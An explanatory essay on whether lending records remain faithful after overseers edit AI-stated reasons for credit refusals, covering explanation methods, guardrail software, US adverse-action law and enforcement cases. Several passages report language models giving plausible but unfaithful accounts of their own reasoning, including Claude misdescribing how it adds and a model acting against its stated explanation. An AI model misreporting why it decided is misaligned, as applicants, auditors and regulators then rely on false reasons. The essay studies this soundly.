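# When an Overseer Edits an AI's Output, Does the Record Still Reflect the Real Decision?

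## What does an overseer edit, and what is the record for?

Banks, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to decide on applications, and these systems often give reasons for their decisions. Many organisations have an *overseer* review the output before it takes effect. The overseer may be a staff member, a program with fixed rules or a second AI model. When an output fails a test, the overseer may change it so that it passes, and the organisation then keeps the changed version as its record of the case. This record may no longer show why the system decided as it did.

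Suppose a man applies to a bank for a personal loan. The bank's model declines him and drafts two reasons: his income is low for the amount he wants, and his account shows frequent money transfers abroad. The decision and reasons, before any edits, are the *draft output*. Before the letter goes out, a program runs a *check*, a test that the output must pass before release. In this case, every reason must appear on the bank's list of *reason codes*, the standard entries that name grounds for refusing credit. The list includes low income but not transfers abroad, so an employee who handles failed cases replaces the second reason with "excessive obligations in relation to income." An edit like this, which gets a failing output through the check, is a *repair*. The file now contains the refusal and two listed reasons, but no record of the reason the employee deleted.

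The employee changed one of the stated reasons for the refusal but left the decision alone. Her repair also changed the *record*, which is what the bank keeps and later shows as its account of the refusal, because the bank saved only the final version. The repair could not change why the model had refused, since the model had already done so.

The employee may have reworded the model's reason or replaced it with a different one. If the model treats regular transfers as a fixed expense, like a loan payment, then "excessive obligations" fairly describes what counted against the applicant. If the model instead learned a pattern in which people who send money abroad default more often, his obligations did not affect the decision. The file looks the same in both cases, and the employee probably does not know which she did.

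### Where the stated reasons come from

Going back to the draft would be of limited help to her, because even the unedited reason is only an account of the computation behind the decision.

Many lenders use a scoring model, which turns an application into a number such as an estimated probability of default, and refuse the application when the number passes a threshold. The model gives no reasons for the number, so a separate method has to derive them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe one such method, which researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed. It first groups related inputs into factors that a lender can explain to an applicant, so several measures of credit history may become one factor. Then, starting from a reference profile that the model would approve, it switches the factors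 one after another to the applicant's values and records how far each switch moves the score. It averages each factor's movements over every possible order of switching, and the factors with the largest averages become the stated reasons.

The arithmetic is exact, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it. But the result depends on choices that played no part in the refusal. A different reference profile or grouping can put a different factor at the top. Long before the bank employee opened the file, somebody had to decide whether to treat transfers abroad as a separate factor or as part of obligations.

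A language model usually has no separate method for explaining its decisions. It writes its reasons word by word, as it writes everything else, either before the answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*, or afterwards, when a user asks it to justify itself. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the same process produces both the reasons and the answer, and that the model cannot observe that process to report on it. They also point out that asking for an explanation can change the answer. A developer therefore cannot assume that the reasons describe a decision the model would have made without the request.

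Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes. A paragraph of reasons can at best summarise those computations, and sometimes it describes a different process. When Anthropic's model Claude adds two numbers, one internal pathway estimates the total while another works out the last digit. When a user asks how it did the sum, Claude describes the method children learn at school, carrying the one. The answer is right and the school method is valid, but Claude didn't use that method.

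*State over Tokens* (2025) argues against relying on a model's stated reasons even when they come before the answer and are available to the model as it decides. A chain of thought can set out a valid route to a solution without matching the computation the model performed, and it can leave out factors that swayed the result. Models can also get simple claims about the input wrong. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidates and state what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints named something the profile contained. Where a complaint was accurate, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one of three experiments, this moved the model's choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. In the other two, the difference was too weak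 to establish.

A model's stated reasons carry some information about its decision, but a reader cannot tell how much from any single explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), every tested model's explanations improved other models' predictions of its behaviour in related cases, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The paper also describes a model that explained its choice in a dilemma about whether to swerve, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

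Some lenders may combine the two arrangements, using a scoring model to decide and a language model to put the computed factors into readable sentences, which adds another source of error. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model narrating the results of an explanation method can omit or invent causes, even when the results are accurate.

### Faithful, plausible and compliant

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what produced the decision, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits this distinction to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, who stressed that an explanation can have one property without the other. Claude's account of its addition is plausible but unfaithful. Describing edited outputs requires a third term, *compliant*, which means that an output passes the check,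 whatever else is true of it.

Suppose transfers abroad really did drive the bank's refusal. Then the draft reason was faithful but did not comply, because it was not on the list. The employee's substitute complies, and almost anyone would believe it, because heavy debt is a common reason to refuse a loan. But it gives a false account of this refusal. If debt had been the model's real reason, the same words would have been faithful, compliant and believable.

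Plausibility depends on who is reading. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. The same is true of overseers, so a sensible reviewer is more likely to edit out the real reason for a decision when that reason is strange. For example, a loan officer may find it odd that sending money abroad should count against anyone, take the draft reason for a mistake by the model, and correct it in good faith.

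*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is about using language models to explain people's decisions, but one of its distinctions also fits the employee well. Wang distinguishes a system that explains a decision from one that receives the outcome and then writes suitable reasons for it. Both can produce fluent, credible text, so a test that rewards credible text will not tell them apart. An employee who sees a refusal and a list of permitted reasons is in the second position. Being sincere does little to ensure that the reasons she gives are the real ones. Wang cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched.

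Establishing that a reason is faithful is much harder than establishing that it complies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which can disagree. Checking compliance takes one comparison with a list, so organisations understandably automate it first.

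### What software does with a failing output

Guardrails AI publishes an open-source library that tests the output of language models and acts on failures. The library is widely followed, with about 7,100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to DEV.co's *guardrails*. One of its ready-made checks does the same thing as the bank's. According to Guardrails AI's *Valid Choices*, the developer supplies a list of acceptable values, and the check fails anything outside it. In the worked example, the list contains three AI companies, and "OpenAI" passes while "Google" fails. The check receives only the value and the list, not the application, score or decision, so a listed reason passes whether or not it had anything to do with the refusal.

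The developer also chooses what happens after a failure. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* sets out the options, which amount to four responses.

| Response | Setting in the library | What would happen to the bank's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | `exception` or `refrain` | The program raises an error or returns nothing, and no letter goes out |
| Ask the model again | `reask` | The model receives a prompt that names the failed test, and writes new reasons |
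| Edit it | `fix`, `filter` or a custom function | The program puts in a replacement, or drops the failing entry and keeps the rest |
| Pass it to a person | `exception` or a custom function, with routing that the developer adds | An employee receives the case |

The library has no setting for passing an output to a person. Guardrails AI advises developers of more complex applications to raise exceptions, so that their own code can handle different failures differently. That code could send some of them to a person. The default setting, `noop`, does none of the four. It logs the failure and lets the output through unchanged. A bank that installed the list check and configured nothing else would send out the letter about transfers abroad.

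Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* applies every setting to the same example, in which a check forbids two rude words and the model has written "damn you!". Blocking returns an empty response, while editing returns "you!", which passes the check but is meaningless. Some checks have no replacement value, but a developer can attach a function that supplies a replacement for the failing text. The library does not require the replacement to be related to the original. In Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, the sample function returns "CUSTOM LOGIC COMPLETE!" regardless of what the model wrote.

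The same page shows how an edit affects the reported result when a sentence containing a person's name and email address is checked for personal data. If the library is set only to log, it reports that validation failed. If it is set to edit, it replaces the name and address with placeholders and reports that validation passed. This is reasonable for a privacy filter, since its purpose is to remove such data. But if the edited text were a stated reason, "passed" would describe the text after the repair, and a reader who saw only that word would learn nothing about the draft.

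Asking the model again can still hide its real reasons, even though the model writes the new text. The prompt identifies the test it failed, and the model can change its answer just to pass. In the library's demonstration, a user asks for a made-up person with an email address while the personal-data check is on. After one repeat request, the model returns placeholders for the name and address. The reply passes, but the user does not get the invented person. Likewise, a model that has learned that "transfers abroad" is not on the list can pick an entry that is.

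An overseer can also be a second model. Han, Avestimehr and He (2025), in *Bridging the Safety Gap*, built a system in which simple rules handle small edits, such as placing a warning above an unsafe link, while a trained model rewrites answers that contain fabricated facts. In their example, a model gives 1988 as the year the Rolling Stones were founded, and the repairing model changes it to 1962. The repairing model fixed 80.7% of the faulty answers in their test. It had a much easier task than the bank's employee, because the reference text supplied with the question contained the correct date, whereas no reference text states why a model refused a loan.

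Passing a case to a person helps most when that person can reopen the decision. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 635 invented applications for small-business insurance, where the right outcome was to accept, reject or refer to a human underwriter. Referral was right for 163 of them. In one, the rule depended on the floor area of a grocery shop, and neither the application nor any outside source gave the figure. An underwriter who receives such a case still has to judge the risk, whereas the bank's employee received a decision that was already closed and fixed only its wording.

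The developer decides whether to keep the draft. Guardrails AI's *History and Logs* lists separate entries for the model's exact output, the output after fixes and the failed checks, so the software holds both the draft and the repaired version. These entries are available "within the current session", so a bank that saves only the final text as its record loses the draft when the session ends.

### Who relies on the record

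The applicant reads the reasons so that he can act on them. He may correct an error in his file, dispute the decision, or change his circumstances and apply again. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." If the applicant pays down his debts because the letter mentions obligations, but the model's output depended on his transfers, the bank will refuse him again.

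A faithful reason may not be enough for him either. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the limit and a home of its own, either of which bars admission. A language model explains the refusal by citing only the assets. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but if the family brings its assets under the limit, the authority will refuse it again because of the home. Across 20 models, Arunkumar found 17,859 explanations of refusals with several possible grounds that gave at least one ground in full. For 37% of them, no change to the facts they cited would have reversed the refusal, though they would have passed a check for true reasons.

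Regulators use the same sentences to check for discrimination. US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons, partly on the theory that a lender who must explain itself is less likely to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues observe that this works only if the reasons are faithful, since otherwise a lender could give a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic such as race. The bank's repair could hide discrimination in this way even if nobody meant to deceive. Sending money abroad is probably more common among immigrants, so a regulator who saw it cited in hundreds of refusals would have cause to ask about national origin, but would have no such cause if those refusals cited "excessive obligations" instead.

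An auditor inside or outside the bank has to judge whether the process worked, often months later and mainly from the file. The edit is evidence for that judgment, because an auditor with only the final text can't tell whether an employee tidied the wording of a sound reason or guessed. Richardson and colleagues want the information kept for review to include any human override as well as the model's own output.

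Developers use stated reasons to find faults in a model. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model that relies on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the outcome in past data but has no real bearing on it. A faithful explanation exposes the feature, while an unfaithful one leads the developer to fix the wrong thing. Transfers abroad may be such a feature in the bank's model. But a developer who tallies the stored reason codes to learn what that model relies on will partly be counting the choices of the employee who repaired them.

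## What must a lender's stated reasons match?

US law addresses the bank employee's position fairly directly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 statute against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant why, or at least that they may ask why. The lender does this in a letter called an *adverse action notice*. Regulation B sets out what the notice must contain, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the regulation, publishes an official commentary with examples. The commentary covers scoring systems and loan officers, not language models, but much of it fits a model whose output someone edits.

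### The factors the lender actually used

Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires the notice to be specific and to give the *principal reasons* for the refusal. A lender can't satisfy it by saying only that the applicant didn't meet its internal policies or reach a qualifying score. Either statement would be true of many refusals, and the applicant couldn't act on it.

The stated reasons must also be the real ones. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the commentary that covers these notices, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. A letter that passes the bank's list check is therefore still unlawful if it misstates those factors.

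A lender that refuses an applicant because of a score also breaks the rule if it omits any factor that was a principal reason. Suppose the bank's program had deleted "transfers abroad" and sent the letter with low income as the only reason. If the transfers were a principal reason, the letter would have broken the rule even if what remained was true. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, though the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A program that trims every list to four therefore complies only if no factor it cuts was a principal reason.

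A lender must disclose the real factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of a car. If transfers abroad led to the refusal, an employee who replaces them with a more sensible reason is breaking the rule, even if she means well. She would not have had to defend the factor in the letter. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so the bank could have written only "transfers abroad." The applicant would have learned which factor counted against him, but not what he would need to change to get the loan.

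Under the commentary, a lender also can't cite gaps in an application as its reason for refusal if it has enough information to decide. Disclosing the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act may separately require, isn't enough either. Even if those factors are accurate, they explain the credit score, and the lender must still explain its own refusal.

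Lists of standard reasons create a further problem when the lender's real reason is not on them. The CFPB's sample notices have a checklist of common reasons and a space for any others. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), guidance that the bureau has since withdrawn, quotes an appendix to Regulation B under which a lender whose reasons are not listed does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed." The circular adds that the lender must change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason. The bank's check prevented its employee from complying in this way, because it fails any reason that is not on the list.

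It is less certain how far a listed reason may depart from the real one. In an example in the appendix, a lender that considers references only from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references," because "insufficient credit references" is broader. The circular went further, with the example of a model that refuses someone because of his profession. The lender probably could not give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if it believed that the profession mattered because of what people in it earn.

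That reasoning is fairly strict on the bank. "Excessive obligations" is accurate if the model counts regular transfers among the applicant's obligations. If the model scores transfers as a separate factor, the phrase is probably too broad, even if transfers predict default only because they use up income.

### What the duty is for

In the same circular, the CFPB wrote that the notice is meant to prevent and expose discrimination, and also to help applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. The bureau cited a 1983 appeals court decision and a 1976 Senate report.

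A repair can easily defeat that last purpose. Suppose the bank's software had misread the man's payments to a foreign-owned shop as transfers abroad. If the letter mentioned transfers, he could probably correct the mistake with a phone call. If it mentioned excessive obligations instead, he would check his debts, find that the bank had recorded them correctly, and conclude that the refusal was sound. The error would stay in the system and might count against him the next time he applied.

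### A model followed by an overseer

Many lenders combine a scoring system with what the CFPB's commentary calls a judgmental system, in which a person assesses the application. When a person decides, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that that person actually reviewed. When a lender uses both systems, the reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. The commentary's examples carry over to a model and an overseer as follows.

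| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The model refuses the applicant, and the overseer leaves the refusal alone | The factors the model scored |
| The model passes the applicant, and a person then refuses him | The factors that person reviewed, even if the model also scored them |
| The score falls in a gray band, where it settles nothing, and a person then refuses him | Both the score and the person's review |
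| A fixed rule refuses him automatically, for example because of a bankruptcy | The specific factor that triggered the rule |

The bank's case belongs in the first row. Its employee made no credit decision, so her own view of the file can't be a reason in the letter. Even if she would have refused the man because of his debts, "Excessive obligations" belongs in the letter only if the model scored his obligations and they were a principal reason for the result.

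The second row rules out the opposite mistake, which is giving the model's reasons for a person's decision. Suppose an overseer overrides a model's approval because a payslip looks odd, but the bank's software still fills in the refusal letter with the applicant's lowest-scoring factors. The letter would describe the model's output accurately but omit the actual reason for the refusal, which was the overseer's doubt about the payslip.

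None of the commentary's examples covers a person reviewing and confirming a model's refusal, which is how many organisations would describe their human oversight. If the reviewer was free to approve the applicant, studied the file and decided against him, the gray-band example seems to fit best, and the notice should draw on both the model's score and her review. If she only glanced at the score and clicked "confirm," she added no judgment of her own, and the first row fits better. Readers can't tell from the final letter which of these she did.

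Language models fit the scheme less well. The commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that amends the regulation, treats any credit system that fails certain statistical criteria as judgmental. A language model that reads an application and recommends refusal would probably count as judgmental, unless the lender had built and validated it as a scoring system. But the comment on judgmental systems refers to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision," and here there may be no such person. The general duty to describe what the lender considered would still apply, but the commentary does not explain how to identify the factors that a language model considered. The model's own stated reasons are an uncertain guide to them.

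Some lenders leave the letters to an outside company. If that company breaks the rules, the CFPB does not hold the lender liable, as long as the lender supplied accurate information in time and kept reasonable procedures to prevent violations. A bank could hardly use this defence if its own staff had made the reasons inaccurate before passing them on.

### The law since 2025

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the notice duty applies to AI. Circular 2022-03 warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and Circular 2023-03 dealt with checklists. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among dozens of documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025.

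The duty did not change. The CFPB had described its circulars as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the bureau. The warning against ticking the nearest factor comes from the regulation's appendix, and the requirement to describe the factors actually used comes from the commentary. Lenders lost detailed guidance about unfamiliar kinds of data. For example, the 2023 circular said that a lender that closes a credit line because of where a customer shops would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" would be too vague. There is now less explicit guidance against a bank describing transfers abroad as "account activity", although the regulation still requires specific reasons.

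The CFPB's April 2026 rule left section 1002.9 of Regulation B, that section's commentary and the sample-form appendix unchanged, and the bureau determined that the rule imposes no new or revised disclosure requirements. Elsewhere in the regulation, the rule removed liability for disparate impact (discrimination by effect rather than intent), narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. In a passage on those programmes, the revised commentary repeats that a lender must notify the people it turns down as section 1002.9 requires.

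The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued to overturn it, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The revised regulation therefore applies for now. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027.

The end of disparate-impact liability changes how the law treats a neutral factor such as transfers abroad. Previously, a lender could break the law unintentionally by using a neutral factor that weighed more heavily on one group, if it couldn't justify the practice. An investigator could start from refusal rates without first establishing why the lender had refused any particular person. Under the revised commentary, a neutral factor is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it intending to favour or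 disadvantage people on that basis. That intent is hard to establish without the lender's real reasons. The rule did not change the notices, but it has arguably made their accuracy more important as evidence.

People other than federal regulators can also use that evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says disparate-impact claims remain possible under the fair lending laws of states such as New York and Illinois. The law firm also points out that applicants can sue under ECOA, and that courts need not accept the CFPB's reading of the statute.

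### Colorado and the European Union

From 1 January 2027, an amended Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies.

In Colorado, then, the bank's applicant should find the transfers among his data even if the letter cited his obligations. An employee who rewrites the reasons doesn't change the inputs, so seeing the data could make the applicant doubt the stated reason. But he couldn't identify the real one, because he wouldn't learn how much the transfers had counted. If the model used hundreds of inputs, he might never notice the transfers.

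Colorado consumers can also request a human review. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state's Department of Law has adopted rules on when a company may decline one. The rules expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, so they cover automated decisions about existing accounts.

In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a company that automatically assesses someone's creditworthiness must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in terms she can understand. Handing over a formula is not enough. The word "actually" has much the same effect there as in the American commentary. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for a further right for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that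 assess creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

### When stated and real reasons differed

Citibank's staff deliberately replaced their real reasons for refusing applicants with other ones, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023). The order covers applications for store-branded and co-branded credit cards that human underwriters decided between 2015 and 2021. The bureau found that staff singled out applicants whose surnames ended in -ian or -yan, especially those living near Glendale, California. Staff assumed these applicants were Armenian Americans, suspected them of planning fraud, and often refused them.

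The underwriters then had to give reasons in the notice. In 2016 one of them asked a colleague, "gimme some reasons I can use," and the colleague sent several. One second later the first employee wrote that the application was "declined due to possible credit abuse." In 2018 another employee asked a manager how to document such refusals, since the bank couldn't tell customers it was refusing them for living in Glendale. Supervisors and trainers had told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Press Call*, Chopra accused the bank of having "fabricated the reasons for the denial."

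"Possible credit abuse" had some connection with what the underwriters thought. They expected these applicants to run up large charges and then leave the country or otherwise not pay. But the phrase left out that they based this suspicion on the applicants' surnames. A reader could not have learned this from the notice. The CFPB relied on internal messages and on statistical analyses showing that Citibank refused these applicants more often than others in a similar position.

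Citibank settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the CFPB's *Citibank, N.A.*, the order required the bank to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million in redress to consumers. The bureau terminated the order on 16 October 2025 and waived any alleged non-compliance with it. By then Citibank had paid both sums and taken steps to prevent future violations.

Staff at the student-loan company Earnest faced nearly the same choice as the bank's employee, if the allegations in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* are right. When they manually refused an applicant, they could select one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu lacked many reasons at various times, and when the real one was missing, they selected another. The office alleged that this violated ECOA because some of the reasons given were inaccurate. It also alleged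 that Earnest knew or should have known that the practice was unfair or deceptive, but not that the company had designed the menu to conceal anything. The employees knowingly substituted reasons, but apparently because the form left them no other way to finish the task.

Some versions of the menu omitted some of the educational variables that Earnest's models scored. These variables included the type of degree, the school's rank and its "cohort default rate," the average rate at which loans associated with a school go into default. The office separately alleged that the cohort default rate, which one model used until September 2017, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. If the menu had no entry for this rate, employees could not have named it in a notice, and applicants and regulators reading the notices would have had no reason to question it.

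Other inaccurate reasons at Earnest allegedly came from ignorance. The company introduced a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to determine why the scoring model had refused the applicant, "without insight as to why the model declined the application." The employee was not replacing a known reason and could do little more than guess.

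Earnest denied the allegations. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (July 2025). The terms require methods to ensure that Earnest uses interpretable models for its lending decisions and can verify each reason on every individual notice. Earnest may no longer use school rank or the cohort default rate. Verifying individual notices is demanding because a method that is right on average can still give a particular applicant the wrong reason.

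The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a January 2025 report on examinations of unnamed lenders, describes poor methods for selecting reasons but gives no sign of substitution. Some auto lenders used AI models with more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that these lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied, including in how they selected reasons when a refusal rested on the model's score. The lenders had also never validated that their selection process gave accurate results.

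The CFPB took the position that a lender using an explanation method must be able to validate its accuracy. It based this partly on Circular 2022-03, which it withdrew four months later, and partly on the commentary, which still stands. The bureau did not report that any particular notice was false. The stated reasons may have been right, but the lenders had no good grounds for thinking so. Examiners directed them to test and validate the methods they used to identify principal reasons. The lenders revised their policies and submitted reports on their validation work. Examiners were still reviewing those reports when the bureau published its findings.

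## How can anyone tell whether a stated reason is the real one?

CFPB examiners told some lenders to validate their methods. Those lenders had an advantage over any applicant or court because they could run the model. Anyone who can run a model can change an application, resubmit it and see whether the score changes. Most tests of faithfulness work this way.

The simplest method is the *counterfactual test*, in which the tester changes one input, leaves the rest alone and sees whether the decision changes. For the bank's applicant, this means submitting the same application without the transfers abroad. If the model now approves him, the transfers mattered. If it still refuses him, the transfers may have had no effect, or they may have worsened his score while his low income was enough to refuse him anyway.

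### Taking factors out and leaving them in

Measures based on the score can pick up that kind of partial effect. Write s(x) for the score of application x, where a higher score counts more strongly towards refusal, and R for the set of factors that the notice names. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures from earlier research:

- *Comprehensiveness* = s(x) − s(x without R). The tester removes the named factors and sees how far the score falls. A large fall means that the score depended on them.
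- *Sufficiency* = s(x) − s(x with only R). The tester keeps the named factors and removes everything else. A small fall means that the named factors support the score by themselves.
- *Infidelity* = the average of (predicted fall − actual fall)². This applies to explanations that give each factor a number. The tester makes a range of changes, uses the numbers to predict how far the score will fall each time, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.

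How a tester removes a stated reason from the input depends on the kind of input. A program can delete words from a text, but a loan application always includes an income figure, so the tester has to replace it with another value, such as one typical of approved applicants.

The three measures can rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case with four factors, A to D, and a score of 20. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Three rival explanations each assign weights to the factors and name the two with the largest weights.

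| Weights for A, B, C, D | Factors named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The explanation that names A and B exactly predicts the effect of each single removal, but A and B alone give a score of only 1. Removing either C or D has little effect because the other largely makes up for its absence, but removing both lowers the score from 20 to 1.

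The counterfactual test can miss this too. If the lender refused everyone who scored above 10, a tester who changed one factor at a time would find that only A made a difference. But the lender would also have approved the applicant if C and D had both been absent.

### How the Wells Fargo procedure chooses reasons

A lender also needs a way to produce the reasons. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe the Wells Fargo procedure and try it on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers. Their model estimates the probability p that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses the applicant if p is above 25%. The procedure works with the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because lenders usually fit their models on that scale.

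The simulated data had ten inputs, and several overlapped, such as credit inquiries over 12 months and credit-card inquiries over 24 months. Changing only one of two overlapping inputs can create an applicant unlike anyone in the data, for whom the model's estimate is unreliable. Nair and colleagues therefore first grouped the inputs into five factors: balances, age of credit history, utilisation (the share of available credit in use), past-due accounts and inquiries.

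The lender then chooses an approved reference applicant. In the example, this was a favourable profile with a 1.6% chance of default, compared with 29.4% for the refused applicant. In log-odds, these are −4.117 and −0.876, so the gap to explain is 3.241.

The next step divides the gap among the factors. Suppose there were only two. Write f for the log-odds, D for the declined applicant's values and A for the approved reference's. Then:

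share of factor 1 = ½ [f(D1, A2) − f(A1, A2)] + ½ [f(D1, D2) − f(A1, D2)]

The first bracket is the effect of switching factor 1 while factor 2 has the reference's value, and the second is the effect of the same switch while factor 2 has the refused applicant's value. The brackets are equal if the factors don't interact. If they do interact, averaging the brackets splits the joint effect between the two factors.

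For K factors, the procedure averages over every possible order of switching:

share of factor k = sum over S of [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [f(S and k switched) − f(S switched)]

S ranges over every set of factors that excludes k, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. The results, which always add up to the whole gap, are called *Shapley values* after Lloyd Shapley, who devised the formula in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. With K factors, the calculation needs 2^K runs of the model, so five factors take 32 runs. Nair and colleagues consider about 20 factors manageable.

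Finally, the lender reports the factors with the largest shares. For this applicant, age of credit history accounted for 59.4% of the gap and inquiries for 36.2%. Balances and utilisation made up the rest, and past-due accounts contributed nothing, because he had none. In his notice, the lender would list a short credit history and too many inquiries.

Grouping can change which reasons a notice includes. Another applicant in the example had several past-due accounts. When Nair and colleagues treated all ten inputs separately, the two largest shares were the number of accounts 30 days past due (31.3%) and the total amount past due (28.9%), with credit age third at 26.5%. A two-reason notice would have given two reasons about late payment and omitted credit age. After grouping, past-due accounts had 75.7% and credit age 30.2%, so the notice would include both. The shares add up to more than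 100% because his balances counted in his favour.

### Compared with whom?

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference applicant open, but it matters a great deal in their example. The approval cutoff of a 25% default probability corresponds to log-odds of about −1.10, so the applicant with the short credit history missed approval by only 0.22. But the procedure explained a gap of 3.24, most of which is the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

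Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the cutoff, since the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving him. One method suggested in the CFPB's commentary also compares him with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point at which the lender would approve the applicant, but caution that the lender can only estimate where that point lies and that a reference that changes with every applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

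Even if lenders compare a refused applicant only with people who barely passed, they must choose which of those people to use. Agus Sudjianto, who co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, tested the effect of this choice in Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The experiment used simulated credit records and was run five times, with 400 refused applicants each time. Each applicant was compared with 50 people who had barely passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant in the model's decision trees. Switching between these groups gave 32% of applicants a different leading reason for refusal. Keeping the same group but replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed the leading reason for about 7%.

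In the case the researchers describe most fully, which they picked because the change was unusually large, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of his revolving credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, but nearly half had no late payments. Compared with that group, late payments contributed 1.87 to his log-odds and revolving credit use contributed a slightly negative amount. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with them, revolving credit use contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. The model and the application were the same in both calculations.

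When he was compared with the random group, the length of his credit history made the second-largest contribution, although his oldest account was more than 24 years old. The calculation was correct. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built the simulation so that a short history lowers the risk of someone who uses much of his credit, so his long history counted against him. A loan officer who saw "length of credit history" in his letter would very likely delete it as a mistake.

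The officer would be judging the reason by her knowledge of who defaults rather than by what moved the score. Sudjianto and Burakov found that, among refused applicants, revolving credit contributed 0.42 to the score gap on average, but added only 0.19 to the evidence of default once the rest of the file was known. Late payments and inquiries can already show much of the same financial stress. A factor can therefore weigh heavily in a refusal but add little to what an experienced lender already knows.

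### When two factors matter only together

Averaging over orders has a drawback when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

Switching either credit history or utilisation alone changes nothing, so whichever switches second receives the full 4. Averaged over the two orders, each receives 2.

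| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

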